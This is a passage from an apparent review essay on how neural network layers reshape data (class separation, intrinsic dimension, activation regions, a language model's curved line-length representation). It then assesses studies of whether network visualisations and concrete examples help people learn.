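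He and Su trained ReLU networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers on small images of clothing. By the end of training, every layer multiplied D by nearly the same factor. In one 20-layer network the factor was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers and fell to about 2% of its original value over 19 layers. The pattern also appeared in AlexNet and a version of VGG trained on small images. In a 20-layer network, it took about 100 passes through the data to emerge. He and Su measured it on the training images, so it may not hold for new ones. PCA plots of an eight-layer network's hidden representations did not show this pattern.

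However, D doesn't measure linear separability. The hidden layer of the XOR network makes the classes linearly separable, but D is still 2 there because the two points of class 0 are far apart. Two bell curves with centres at −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1 have a lower D of 1, although they overlap and the best threshold misclassifies 16% of points.

This difference between measures may explain an apparent conflict with Doimo's *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025). Doimo looked for peaks in the density of hidden representations, places where many photographs cluster together. At layer 34 of ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers, there was only one peak. By layer 97 there were two, one for animals and one for objects. Peaks for individual classes emerged only around layer 140. Doimo concludes that the change isn't gradual in this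 network, although it was more gradual in a vision transformer.

Peaks in the density can appear suddenly even when classes separate steadily. Suppose that two equal bell-shaped classes on a line move apart a little at each layer, with D falling by the same factor each time. Their combined density has a single peak until the centres are more than two standard deviations apart, which is exactly when D falls below 1. A second peak then appears. Testing whether this happens in ResNet152 would require measuring D and the peaks in the same layers.

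Separating classes more also isn't always better. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* that too much separation can lead to overfitting, because the features that help with new data require the classes to stay somewhat entangled.

### Predicting the next token

A language model's classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. In *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, He and Su (2024) report that in many open language models, each layer improves prediction by about the same factor. They fitted a linear regression from each layer's hidden representation to the next token's number in the vocabulary, and measured the share of variance left unexplained.

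This is a strange way to measure prediction, because token numbers are only labels. If "cat" is token 500 and "dog" is token 20,000, a guess halfway between them is an unrelated token. Renumbering the vocabulary would change the result without changing what the model predicts. The effect was also small in GPT-1, where each layer multiplied the unexplained share by about 0.993, so ten layers would reduce it by only 7%. The pattern was noisy in two models trained to fill in missing words and absent in T5, which uses one network to process its input and another to generate its output.

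*Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which token it would predict. The correct token typically emerged around the middle layers, and later layers made it more probable. The logit lens can miss information that an earlier layer stores in a different form, but it tests the prediction itself. These results give little reason to think that every layer contributes equally.

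### Dimension rises and then falls

A set of points in a wide layer may need far fewer coordinates than the layer has neurons. The smallest number that describes the points without losing much information is their intrinsic dimension. One way to estimate it, called TwoNN, uses only the distances between neighbours:

1. For each point, divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. Call the ratio μ.
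2. If the points are spread evenly over short distances on a d-dimensional manifold, the share of points with μ above any number m is 1/mᵈ.
3. Find the d that best fits the measured ratios. For N points, this is N divided by the sum of ln μ.

On a line, half of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. On a plane, a quarter of them do, and in ten dimensions, about one in a thousand do.

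*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to 14 image classifiers. In the VGG and ResNet families, the dimension of a single class of photographs rose to between 100 and 120 about a fifth to two-fifths of the way through the network, then fell. For photographs from all classes together, the dimension was about 12 to 25 in the last hidden layer, which had 512 to 4,096 neurons. Networks with a lower dimension in that layer were more accurate on new photographs (a correlation of 0.94 between dimension and error). In untrained networks the dimension hardly changed between layers, and in a network trained on shuffled labels it stayed high in the last hidden layer.

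The rise is harder to interpret than the fall. A ReLU network can't raise the true dimension of its input, because it is affine on each region and an affine map can't turn a line into a plane. But it can stretch the data in directions where it was too thin to affect the estimate. Suppose 100 points lie on a strip 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide. Neighbours are several units apart along the strip, so the width hardly affects the distances between them and TwoNN estimates a dimension close to 1. If a layer stretches the width to 1,000, the estimate rises to about 2.

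*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives a similar warning about stretched data. In its own convolutional networks, trained on artificial data, the measured dimension fell at every layer.

Ansuini and colleagues also found that the data curves strongly. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, capturing 90% of the variance took about 200 directions, although the intrinsic dimension was only about 18.

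Transformers show a similar rise and fall in dimension. Valeriani, Doimo and Cuturello (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, found it in models trained on proteins and images. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, tested five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. They passed 20-token passages through each model and measured the dimension of the last token's hidden representations. The dimension was in the tens at most, even though the layers had 4,096 neurons. In four models the main peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth it came later. A smaller second peak usually appeared near the end.

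When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens, the dimension stayed low throughout. The peak also grew during training, so it seems to reflect something the models learn about language.

Attention may also explain the rise in these models. At the input, the last token's vector depends only on that token and its position. Attention then adds information about the 19 tokens before it, so passages that end in the same token start at the same point but can spread out in new directions. This does not happen in a small network that receives its whole input at once.

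Networks with the same rise and fall in dimension can also capture meaning at different points along it. In the models Valeriani and colleagues studied, the middle layers where the dimension had fallen captured meaning best. In the language models, Cheng and colleagues found that meaning first became available around the peak.

Several studies have since reported surprisingly constant dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found a peak of about 19 to 22 in six models with layers 768 to 2,048 neurons wide. Some of this agreement may come from the method, since Ansuini and colleagues warn that TwoNN tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports similar values, about 20 to 25, for the paths that hidden representations follow during reasoning.

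An average over all tokens can also hide differences between them. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) found that, in two encoders and two decoders, the dimension rose and fell earlier for grammatical words such as "the" and "of" than for nouns and verbs.

### What the small pictures leave out

Attention is the biggest difference between a language model and the networks in the small pictures. A layer in a small network sends each input point to one fixed place, so we can draw a grid before and after the layer. Attention moves a token's vector by an amount that depends on the other tokens. Suppose each token is a single number and attention averages it with the previous token. A token at 1 then moves to 0.5 if the previous token is at 0, but to 2 if the previous token is at 3, so no single warped grid can show both moves.

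If we treated the whole passage as one point, the layer would again be an ordinary map. But for the 20-token passages that Cheng and colleagues used, the space of these points would have 81,920 axes.

Transformers and ResNets also have residual connections, which can help a network fold its input but can also prevent merging. If a layer turns x into x + f(x), two inputs map to the same point only if f cancels the gap between them. If f always changes by less than the distance between its inputs, no two points can merge. A plain ReLU layer with as many neurons as inputs always flattens part of its input space, merging points that adding x back can keep apart.

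Most transformers also normalise each vector before an attention or feedforward step. The usual method subtracts the average of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. With two neurons, this would send every point on the plane to (1, −1) or (−1, 1), except those with two equal coordinates. For example, (5, 1) and (100, 2) would both land on (1, −1). With three neurons, the points would land on a circle. A warped grid therefore can't show normalisation properly in a layer narrow enough to draw. In the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, the residual connection still carries the original vector past this step, so later layers can use its length.

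Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, is also missing from the pictures. A feature here is something the network keeps track of, such as whether a photograph contains a wheel. We can store three features on a plane by giving them directions 120° apart, as in the hand-built network that separated the disc from the ring. To read a feature back, we measure how far the point lies along its direction and apply ReLU:

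| Features present | Readings before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

ReLU removes the interference completely when only one of the three features is present. With two, the readings are too weak, and with all three they fall to zero. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at a time. A small network trained to separate two classes has little need for superposition, so its pictures don't show that one neuron in a large model may respond to several unrelated things.

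### Regions as units of explanation

One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Researchers often look instead for directions, or combinations of neurons, that each have one meaning. But a direction's meaning can also change. When Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) lengthened the hidden representation of a cougar photograph without changing its direction, the network classified it as a cheetah. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, their paper, proposed using activation regions, which are polytopes (flat-sided shapes), to deal with these problems.

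Crossing into a neighbouring region switches only one neuron on or off, so the network usually treats inputs in nearby regions similarly. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that a feature is a group of nearby regions. They tested three predictions derived from this idea.

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" first predicted that small parts of hidden space would have one meaning even where directions have several. It grouped nearby hidden representations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2, and most groups had a clear meaning, such as strings of DNA letters. Grouping by activation pattern also produced meaningful groups. But most directions found by a standard method in the same networks also had a single meaning, so the result gives little reason to prefer regions to directions.

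They also predicted that more region boundaries would lie between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To allow for distance, they divided the number of neurons that differed between two activation patterns by the distance between the hidden representations. Trained InceptionV1 had more boundaries per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class, especially in later layers, but an untrained version did not. This fits the evidence from smaller networks that training gathers boundaries near where the class changes, though the difference was small.

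The third prediction was that lengthening or shortening a hidden representation would change the predicted class where the representation crossed many region boundaries. This was only partly right. A dense shell of boundaries surrounded the origin, but the class often changed much further out, where boundaries were sparse.

A little algebra shows why this can happen. Multiply a hidden representation h by t. A neuron in the next layer with weights w and bias b switches at

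t = −b / (w · h)

If a neuron's bias is small compared with w · h, the neuron switches close to the origin, whatever the direction of h. Further out, the order of two classes' scores can change within one region. For example, if the scores are 3 + t and 1 + 2t, the second class scores higher once t passes 2, without any neuron switching.

There are other reasons to doubt that regions are the right units. Every ReLU network has them, including one with random weights, so finding them doesn't show that they mean anything. Grouping also puts each hidden representation in only one group, although a photograph may contain both a dog and a car. The forum version of *Interpreting neural networks through the polytope lens* acknowledges this problem and suggests looking for several overlapping components in the activation patterns.

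In an online discussion of the proposal, Sharkey pointed out that neighbouring regions can behave very differently if the neuron that switches has large weights. He thought it important to find a good measure of this difference before using regions in explanations. He also argued that regions and directions can both be meaningful. If every boundary passed through the origin, each region would extend outwards forever, and lengthening a vector would never move it into another region.

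In language models, attention multiplies values that depend on the input, so it isn't affine on any fixed set of regions. GPT-2 also uses GELU instead of ReLU. Its activation patterns can still be useful for grouping inputs, but they don't divide the whole model into affine pieces.

By 2025, Sharkey was working on a different approach, described in AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), that breaks up a network's parameters instead of its activations. Regions still exactly describe image classifiers such as the modified VGG16 that SplineCam can map, but it is much less clear whether they make such networks easier to understand.

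### A language model that bends a count

One of the closest matches to the small pictures comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. It can continue a text whose lines all break at the same width, although it receives tokens and never sees the page. To do so, it has to work out whether the next word will fit on the line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain how it does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*:

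1. Early layers add up the lengths of the tokens on the current line. The hidden representations of the running count lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions.
2. Attention heads twist this curve to compare the count with the line width, which gives an estimate of how many characters are left.
3. The model stores the characters left and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't.

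The last step is easy to draw. If r is the number of characters left and n is the length of the next word, the word fits when n is at most r. On a plane with axes r and n, the boundary is the straight line n = r.

Placing the counts on a curve helps attention compare them. Attention compares two vectors by their dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. If the model stored each count as a single number, the dot product of 40 with itself would be 1,600, but with 80 it would be 3,200, so 40 would score higher with 80 than with itself. If the counts are instead points on a circle of radius 1, the dot product of two points is the cosine of the angle between them, which is highest when the counts match. Rotating one set of points by a fixed angle makes each count match a slightly larger one, which helps the model detect that the end of the line is near. The curve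 in Claude is more complicated than a circle, but the same reasoning helps to explain the twist.

Gurnee and colleagues also changed the hidden representations directly and checked how this affected the model's predictions. This is stronger evidence than a plot or a measurement of dimension, neither of which shows that a model uses the shape in its representations. But they studied one model on one well-defined task with an obvious number to represent, and a concept such as sarcasm may not have a comparable curve.

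The example supports part of what the small pictures suggest, since the model rearranges a curved set of points until a flat boundary is enough for the decision. It doesn't show that the model works by repeated many-to-one folding, and most of the rearranging depends on attention, which the pictures don't include.

### Olah's doubts about topology

Olah, whose 2014 post made many of the small pictures popular, has since become more sceptical of topology. In May 2025, he wrote in an online comment on an essay based on that post that he had tried hard to understand neural networks through topology. He had found it useful in places but had not made much progress with it after a decade. He said he had more success with the idea that concepts correspond to directions, and with circuits, which are networks of connected concepts.

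Olah had already discussed the gap between small and large systems in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He studied small parts of networks because researchers can check objectively whether they have understood them. But the largest circuit they had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He was optimistic about closing this gap, partly because large models might become easier to understand in some ways.

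Large models may also contain features that smaller ones don't. Olah describes a neuron in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, that responds to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and the word "banana". He and his colleagues hadn't seen such abstract neurons in earlier image models. This is a reason to study large models directly, although the difference could come from CLIP's training on captions as well as from its size. He also reports that many simpler features in CLIP's early layers appear in other image models too, so some findings carry over.

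Olah's 2025 comment describes one researcher's experience, and others still find geometry useful. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* uses the shape of object manifolds to study how brains and artificial networks recognise objects. Olah himself co-wrote *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which came out later in 2025 and argues for combining features with geometry.

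These positions are easier to reconcile if we separate topology from geometry. Distances, angles and straightness are not topological properties, because a homeomorphism can change all of them. But linear separability depends on straightness, estimates of intrinsic dimension depend on distances, and attention depends on angles and lengths. A topological description of Claude's running count would include little more than a curve with two ends, and would leave out the bends that the comparison depends on.

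Topology is most useful for proving that something is impossible, as Ren and Lim did for linked classes in narrow layers, but large models usually have layers wide enough to avoid such obstacles. The geometric lessons carry over better. Training tends to make classes easier to separate, and Claude's line-breaking shows a large model bending a representation for a purpose. Directions also appear in the small pictures, since even the XOR network's output layer measures how far a point lies along one direction. The pictures are a much poorer guide to how a large model produces such arrangements of its data.

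## Studies of people learning with network visualisations

The other question is whether pictures of small networks help people reason about larger ones. Several research groups have built interactive visualisations of neural networks and tried them with students, but most asked for the students' opinions and didn't test what they had learned.

### A picture inside every neuron

*Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes TensorFlow Playground, which, like ConvNetJS, trains a small network in the user's browser. The user picks an artificial data set, chooses the number of layers and neurons, the activation function and other settings, and presses play.

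Playground keeps the input plane fixed, unlike the warped grid. Each neuron appears as a small square, coloured by the neuron's output at every point on the plane. A larger square on the right shows the whole network's output. If Playground drew the XOR network, the square for ReLU(x₁ + x₂) would be blank on one side of a diagonal line, with colour growing steadily stronger on the other, and the output square would show the diagonal band.

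The squares make it easy to see, for example, when a neuron in a middle layer has already learned the whole classification, which makes the later layers unnecessary. It is harder to see which inputs a layer merges. Two points merge only if they have the same colour as each other in every square of that layer, so the user would have to compare them square by square.

Playground can also supply extra inputs calculated from the original two, such as x₁² and x₁x₂. Teachers can use these to show that a linear classifier can produce a curved boundary on the original plane if its inputs are nonlinear functions of x₁ and x₂. For example, if the inputs are x₁² and x₂², the straight boundary x₁² + x₂² = 1/4 is a circle of radius 1/2 on the original plane, so a network with no hidden layers can separate the disc from the ring.

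Smilkov and colleagues say that Playground helps users build a mental model of the mathematics, but their evidence is how people reacted to it. Onlookers laughed and gasped as a network tried and failed to classify two spirals, and people on Reddit competed to find settings that worked. This suggests that people enjoy Playground, but they could have found those settings by trial and error, without understanding why they worked.

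### Asking users what they think

In *NeuroViz*, Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) compared Playground with five other existing tools and their own, also called NeuroViz. Their tool shows a network as a diagram of neurons and connections, without drawing the input space. Green pulses move forward as the network calculates its output, and red pulses move back as it calculates changes to its weights.

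The 31 participants were graduate students in computer science and data science. All had already learned about neural networks in their courses, and 39% described themselves as advanced. They explored each tool freely for 5 to 7 minutes and then filled in a questionnaire. It included the System Usability Scale, which combines ten ratings into a score out of 100. NeuroViz scored 80.97 and Playground 77.82, while the other five tools scored between 59.76 and 67.18.

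The gap between the top two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.455 even before correcting for multiple comparisons). Students named Playground the most effective tool slightly more often than NeuroViz (12 mentions to 10). They ranked NeuroViz slightly higher for usefulness and Playground slightly higher for clarity.

Sharma and Rawassizadeh were too strict in some of their other comparisons. They corrected twice for making six comparisons, multiplying each p-value by six and also dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, when either would have been enough. With a single correction, NeuroViz also scored significantly higher on usability than the image-classifier tool CNN Explainer, and students found NeuroViz significantly less demanding than every tool except Playground.

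They also claim too much when they report that over 70% of participants came to see training as more transparent. That figure is 19 of the 26 participants who gave a clear answer, and the question was about the tools in general, not NeuroViz in particular.

More importantly, the study measured opinions and not performance. A student can find a tool easy to use and still be unable to predict what the network on the screen will do. Since all the participants already knew the subject, we also can't tell whether beginners would learn anything from these tools. One participant doubted that a newcomer would understand NeuroViz without more guidance.

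*GAN Lab* (Kahng, Thorat and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to the pictures of warped grids. It teaches generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns random points into imitation data, and the discriminator tries to tell the imitations from real data. *GAN Lab* limits the data to two dimensions so that it can show how the generator bends a square grid into the shape of the data.

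An early version of Kahng and colleagues' tool showed only the final warped grid, which puzzled many users because they couldn't tell it had started out square. Kahng and colleagues then added an animation of the square grid warping, and they say that all users understood it immediately. This is a good reason to animate the grid, but the observation was informal and concerned whether people could read the picture, not what they learned from it.

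Kahng and Chau followed up with *How Does Visualization Help People Learn Deep Learning?*, a study of six people using GAN Lab. Five were PhD students who had taken a course in deep learning, and the sixth was an undergraduate with research experience. After a short introduction to GANs and the tool, they explored it while thinking aloud, then rated it on twelve questions. The average ratings ranged from 5.5 to 6.5 out of 7. The lowest was for understanding what the generator does, which the warped grid illustrates. With only six people, the low rating may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the grid was especially helpful.

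Kahng and Chau also studied 20 weeks of clicks on the public website. Of the 6,828 people who clicked on anything, they analysed the 1,239 who clicked at least 25 times. In this group, 61% turned on the animation of the warped grid, and 27% adjusted settings such as the learning rate while a network was training. Many visitors evidently explored the tool unprompted. But these were the most active 18% of users, and their clicks don't show whether they understood what they saw.

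Kahng and Chau acknowledge that understanding is hard to measure. For a simple algorithm, researchers can ask people to predict the next step, such as where a new number will go in a search tree. Kahng and Chau warn that such questions may not suit modern networks, which are more complex and partly random.

This difficulty seems manageable for small networks. Once trained, such a network always gives the same output for the same input, so a test could ask learners to sketch its decision boundary or say which points a layer merges. Other questions have the same answer however training turns out, such as whether tanh layers with two neurons can separate the disc from the ring.

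Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) worried that people may struggle to apply what they learn from Playground's artificial two-dimensional data to more realistic data and models. Their tool, *CNN Explainer*, instead shows how a small convolutional network classifies real photographs. The concern is plausible, but they tested neither it nor whether learning from photographs transfers better.

Researchers watched 16 students use CNN Explainer in sessions of about 50 minutes. On average, the students rated their knowledge of convolutional networks at about 2 out of 5. After a short introduction, they explored the tool while thinking aloud. They rated it above 6 out of 7 on average on every question except whether it was easy to understand.

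The students rated the animations highest, one of which shows a small window of weights sliding across an image. But they didn't say they understood this operation until they had also read the text or worked through the formula. One said it was hard to understand from the animation alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that animations may help learners check an idea they have already formed, but say that testing this would take a controlled experiment.

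Some students wanted to know why the network has the layers it has. One asked why it needs ReLU, and another said he could calculate each layer's output but didn't know what the calculation was for. Pictures of small networks may be more useful here, because they show that layers without a nonlinearity such as ReLU combine into a single affine map. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest letting users of their tool replace ReLU with a linear function and see how the predictions change.

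### Comparisons with text and still images

*Teaching Principal Component Analysis Through Multiple Representations*, a bachelor's thesis by Vlădăreanu (2026), suggests that people may not learn the most from the tools they like the most, so high ratings may not be good evidence of learning. Vlădăreanu taught PCA, the projection that keeps the most variance, to 27 first-year computer science students. She divided them into two groups with similar scores on a mathematics test. One group studied text with still images, and the other used narrated videos and interactive plots. Both had 30 minutes to study and 20 minutes for a test.

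The group with still images scored significantly higher overall and on questions about applying PCA in new situations, such as image compression. The groups didn't differ significantly in conceptual understanding or problem-solving. Yet students preferred the interactive plots for building geometric intuition. Vlădăreanu suggests that the interactive plots may have overloaded the students, given them a false sense of understanding, or taken up too much of the 30 minutes to explore. A longer study period would help test the last explanation.

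This was a small study, and it followed up an earlier experiment that found the opposite for PCA. The earlier experiment, reported in *Are Interactive Visualizations in Machine Learning Education Helping Students?* (Rențea, Migut and Krijthe, 2025), compared interactive and static versions of the same lessons. The interactive version significantly improved students' knowledge of PCA but made no difference to their motivation or their knowledge of gradient descent. Gradient descent is the more relevant topic here because it is how networks train. Together, the two experiments don't show that interactive visualisations generally help or harm learning.

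The nearest comparison involving neural networks themselves is by Bäuerle, Albus and colleagues (2022). Their tool, *exploRNN*, teaches people about recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward from earlier steps. Learners can watch a network train and then look inside one of its cells. In the experiment, 37 people learned from either exploRNN or text.

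The text group did better on superficial knowledge, but exploRNN was particularly helpful for deeper understanding, and its users found learning significantly easier. A test of simple facts alone would not have shown the tool's main benefit.

Even so, we can learn little from this result about pictures of small networks, because exploRNN doesn't show a network bending its input space. Its learning goals covered what recurrent networks are for, how their cells work, how to set up training and where one could use them. None of these involves predicting how a particular network will behave. Feijóo-García and colleagues (2025) also measured learning, in 56 people studying neural networks, but they compared a headset with a desktop computer, not pictures with another way of teaching.

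### Lessons in schools

Studies in schools have come closer to testing whether students can reason about a network. In *Learning to Think Like A Neuron in Middle School*, Touretzky, Gardner-McCune and colleagues observed 21 seventh-grade students using Neuron Sandbox, a tool that simulates a linear threshold unit. This is a single neuron that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold.

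In the first problem, the neuron's output should indicate whether someone can make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, which requires both ingredients. If both weights are 1, the sums for the four possible cases are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so a threshold of 1.5 gives the right answer every time.

On the first day, the class solved this problem together and then tried others with the tool. Neuron Sandbox highlights wrong answers in red and draws lines to show how numbers pass through the neuron, but this wasn't enough, and many students later said they had been guessing. The researcher and the teacher decided to repeat the lesson the next day with a worksheet that broke the calculation into small steps. The students then did much better:

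| Problem | Correct | Incorrect | Blank or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich: find the threshold | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Boots: find the threshold when either input is enough | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| Picnic: find the threshold when both weights are 2 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Playing outside: find a weight | 13 | 0 | 8 |

The sandwich result is weak evidence because the class again solved that problem together. The last problem is more interesting because students had to find a weight after practising only with thresholds on the worksheets. All 13 students who finished it got it right. But it was optional and used a modified worksheet, so the students who attempted it were probably those who had found the earlier problems easiest.

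These students learned to reason about a single neuron of the kind they had practised with. It's hard to say how much the tool contributed, because there was no comparison group and the worksheet came with an extra day of practice. Most of the students were also high achievers.

The study didn't test a picture of the input space either. Neuron Sandbox can plot the decision boundary, but that mode is meant for high schools and these students didn't have access to it. On such a plot, solving the sandwich problem means sliding the line x₁ + x₂ = threshold until only the corner (1, 1) is beyond it. Some students might find this easier than comparing sums in a table.

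*Interactive Simulation Tool to Enhance Understanding and Programming of Single Layer Perceptron* (Quach and Hsieh, 2026) describes using a picture of this kind with older students. A perceptron is a single neuron with a simple learning rule. The simulation shows points from two classes on a plane, with a straight line that moves whenever the perceptron misclassifies a point.

One of the study's test questions describes a perceptron with weights (−3, 2.5) and asks what it will do with the point (1, 2), which belongs to the positive class. The weighted sum is −3 × 1 + 2.5 × 2 = 2, which is above zero, so the perceptron correctly predicts the positive class and its weights don't change. If the point had belonged to the negative class, the rule would have subtracted twice the point from the weights, giving (−5, −1.5). The sum would then be −8, which puts the point on the correct side of the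 line.

A class of 23 students aged 16 to 18 took the lesson. They first trained an image classifier with a ready-made tool, then used the simulation, and finally programmed a perceptron to classify handwritten digits. In the full paper, their average test score rises from 16.00 before the lesson to 22.20 after it, with a p-value of 0.0753, so the increase isn't significant at the usual level of 0.05. An earlier abstract gives the class size as 25 and reports "a statistical improvement".

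The test had five questions, and the average scores are evidently the mean number of students who answered a question correctly. Correct answers therefore rose from 80 to 111 out of a possible 115, or from 70% to 97%. This large improvement missed statistical significance partly because the calculation compared five questions instead of 23 students. Comparing each student's two scores might well have given a significant result.

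The same mix-up affects another finding. The variance of the scores fell sharply, which Quach and Hsieh take as a sign that the lesson brought all the students to a similar level. But this is the variance between questions, not between students, so the fall shows that the class ended up doing about equally well on every question.

We also can't tell how much of the improvement came from the visualisation, because the study had no comparison class and every student programmed the perceptron as well. Over 95% agreed that the visualisation helped them understand the algorithm, but 87% felt that programming it had helped too.

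### No test found on larger networks

None of these studies asked learners to predict anything about a larger network than the one they had studied.

One search of arXiv and one of the general web found no controlled trial in which people learned from pictures of small networks and were then tested on a larger model. Such a trial may still exist, because two searches can easily miss a study and neither covered PubMed or news sites.

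Anyone designing such a study would have to choose the questions carefully. Kahng and colleagues expect the general ideas people learn from GAN Lab to apply to GANs that produce images. But they say it is an open problem whether specific behaviours, such as mode collapse, carry over from two dimensions to many. In mode collapse, the generator sends all its random points to nearly the same place. A student could understand this perfectly in the small network and still make a wrong prediction about a large one if the large network behaves differently.

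The table groups the studies of neural network lessons and tools by what they measured. "Liking" includes ratings of how easy or useful a tool seemed.

| Outcome | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Smilkov and colleagues | Informal reactions to Playground, mostly positive |
| Liking | Sharma and Rawassizadeh | 80.97 out of 100 for NeuroViz and 77.82 for Playground |
| Liking | Kahng and Chau | 5.5 to 6.5 out of 7 for GAN Lab |
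| Liking | Wang and colleagues | Above 6 out of 7 for CNN Explainer on all questions but one |
| Recall and understanding | Bäuerle and colleagues | Text better for superficial knowledge, exploRNN for deeper understanding |
| Recall and understanding | Quach and Hsieh | 70% correct before the lesson and 97% after, with no comparison group |
| Prediction on the same kind of network | Touretzky and colleagues | 13 to 20 of 21 students correct on each problem, with worksheets and no comparison group |
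| Prediction on the same kind of network | Quach and Hsieh | Part of the same five-question test, with no separate score |
| Prediction on a larger network | None found | No result |

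## What research on learning from pictures and simple cases predicts

Research on teaching subjects other than neural networks gives indirect evidence about what people might learn from pictures of small networks. Researchers have taught programming with animations and tested whether simple examples of a mathematical rule help students use it elsewhere.

### Animations of algorithms

An algorithm animation shows the steps of a computer procedure, for example by drawing numbers as bars and swapping them until they are in order. Teachers and students generally like these animations, according to *Algorithm Visualization*, but experiments have had mixed results on whether students learn more from them.

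Hundhausen, Douglas and Stasko (2002) reviewed 24 experiments on algorithm visualisation. According to lecture slides from Saarland University, more than 40% found no significant result. The reviewers concluded that how students use an animation seems to matter more than what they see. For example, a student might pause a sorting animation to predict the next swap instead of only watching it.

A meta-analysis averages the size of an effect across experiments. This is better than counting significant results, because a small experiment can easily miss a real benefit. A common measure of effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. *A meta-analysis of teaching and learning computer programming* (2020) found g = 0.44 for visualisation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.58. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student taught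 with visualisation would score higher than about 67% of the comparison group. But this figure also covers visual programming languages such as Scratch, in which students build programs out of blocks, so it may not apply to animations alone.

The benefit of visualisations also depends on what they are compared with. According to the Saarland slides, electronic materials with animations beat lectures in several studies, but comparisons with textbooks were less clear. *Evaluating Algorithm Visualizations, Debuggers, and Execution Toward Helping Students Understand Code* (2024) describes a randomised experiment with 421 undergraduates. Visualisations helped about as much as debuggers, which let programmers step through running code, though visualisations may have helped more when the code was more complex.

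For pictures of networks, this suggests asking learners to predict what a layer will do before they play the animation. For example, if a layer outputs ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), they could work out that (−1, 2) will land at (0, 2). It's less clear that the benefit would extend to larger networks. A sorting algorithm follows the same steps on a longer list, whereas a large network may contain parts that the small one lacks.

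Some evidence also supports showing the same idea in several ways, such as with a warped grid, a decision boundary and a formula. In *Are All Domains the Same?*, Liu, Ji and Guo (2026) combined 15 studies of mathematics teaching and found that several representations worked better than one (g = 0.286, 95% CI 0.069 to 0.502), though the effects varied greatly between studies. They explain that extra representations can overload students who have to work out how they fit together. A lesson with both drawings of the XOR network should therefore point out which inputs land on the straight boundary in hidden space.

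### Abstract and concrete examples

Kaminski, Sloutsky and Heckler (2008) tested whether concrete examples help students apply a mathematical rule to something new. Trninic, Kapur and Sinha (2019), in *The Disappearing “Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math”*, describe the main experiment. Undergraduates learned a three-element system that works like addition, except that each sum is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 3, so 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 2 = 1 and 1 + 2 = 0.

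The concrete group learned the rules from pictures of measuring cups that were one-third full, two-thirds full or completely full. They had to work out how much liquid was left over after combining cups. For instance, two cups that are each two-thirds full fill one cup and leave one-third of a cup. The abstract group learned equivalent rules for combining a flag, a square and a circle.

Both groups then had to work out the rules of a children's game with new objects, such as a vase. The researchers told them that the game followed the same rules as the lesson and gave them four examples. The groups had scored about the same on the lesson, but the abstract group scored 76% on the game, against 44% for the other group.

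The headline of Ohio State University's announcement, *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008), overstates the result. The concrete group learned the original system almost as well as the abstract group but had difficulty with the new task.

De Bock, Deprez and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?*, repeated the experiment with a second new task. They argued that the children's game was abstract, since nothing about a vase suggests how it should combine with other objects. So they gave some students a concrete task about slices of pizza instead. Students who had learned from cups did better on the pizza task than those who had learned from symbols, but worse on the game.

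Trninic and colleagues then changed which cup stood for zero. In the original lesson it was the full cup, so 3/3 + 3/3 = 3/3. They used an empty cup instead, which gives 1/3 + 2/3 = 0/3 left over. They also presented every task as a children's game, because the original stories for the concrete lessons were odd, such as one in which a pizzeria's cook systematically burned part of every order.

| Study | Examples in the lesson | Score on the lesson | New abstract task | New concrete task |
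|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaminski and colleagues | Abstract | 80% | 76% | Not tested |
| Kaminski and colleagues | Concrete | 76% | 44% | Not tested |
| De Bock and colleagues | Abstract | 64–71% | 75% | 73% |
| De Bock and colleagues | Concrete | 76–77% | 50% | 84% |
| Trninic and colleagues | Abstract | 70% | 78% | 90% |
| Trninic and colleagues | Concrete | 95% | 73% | 95% |

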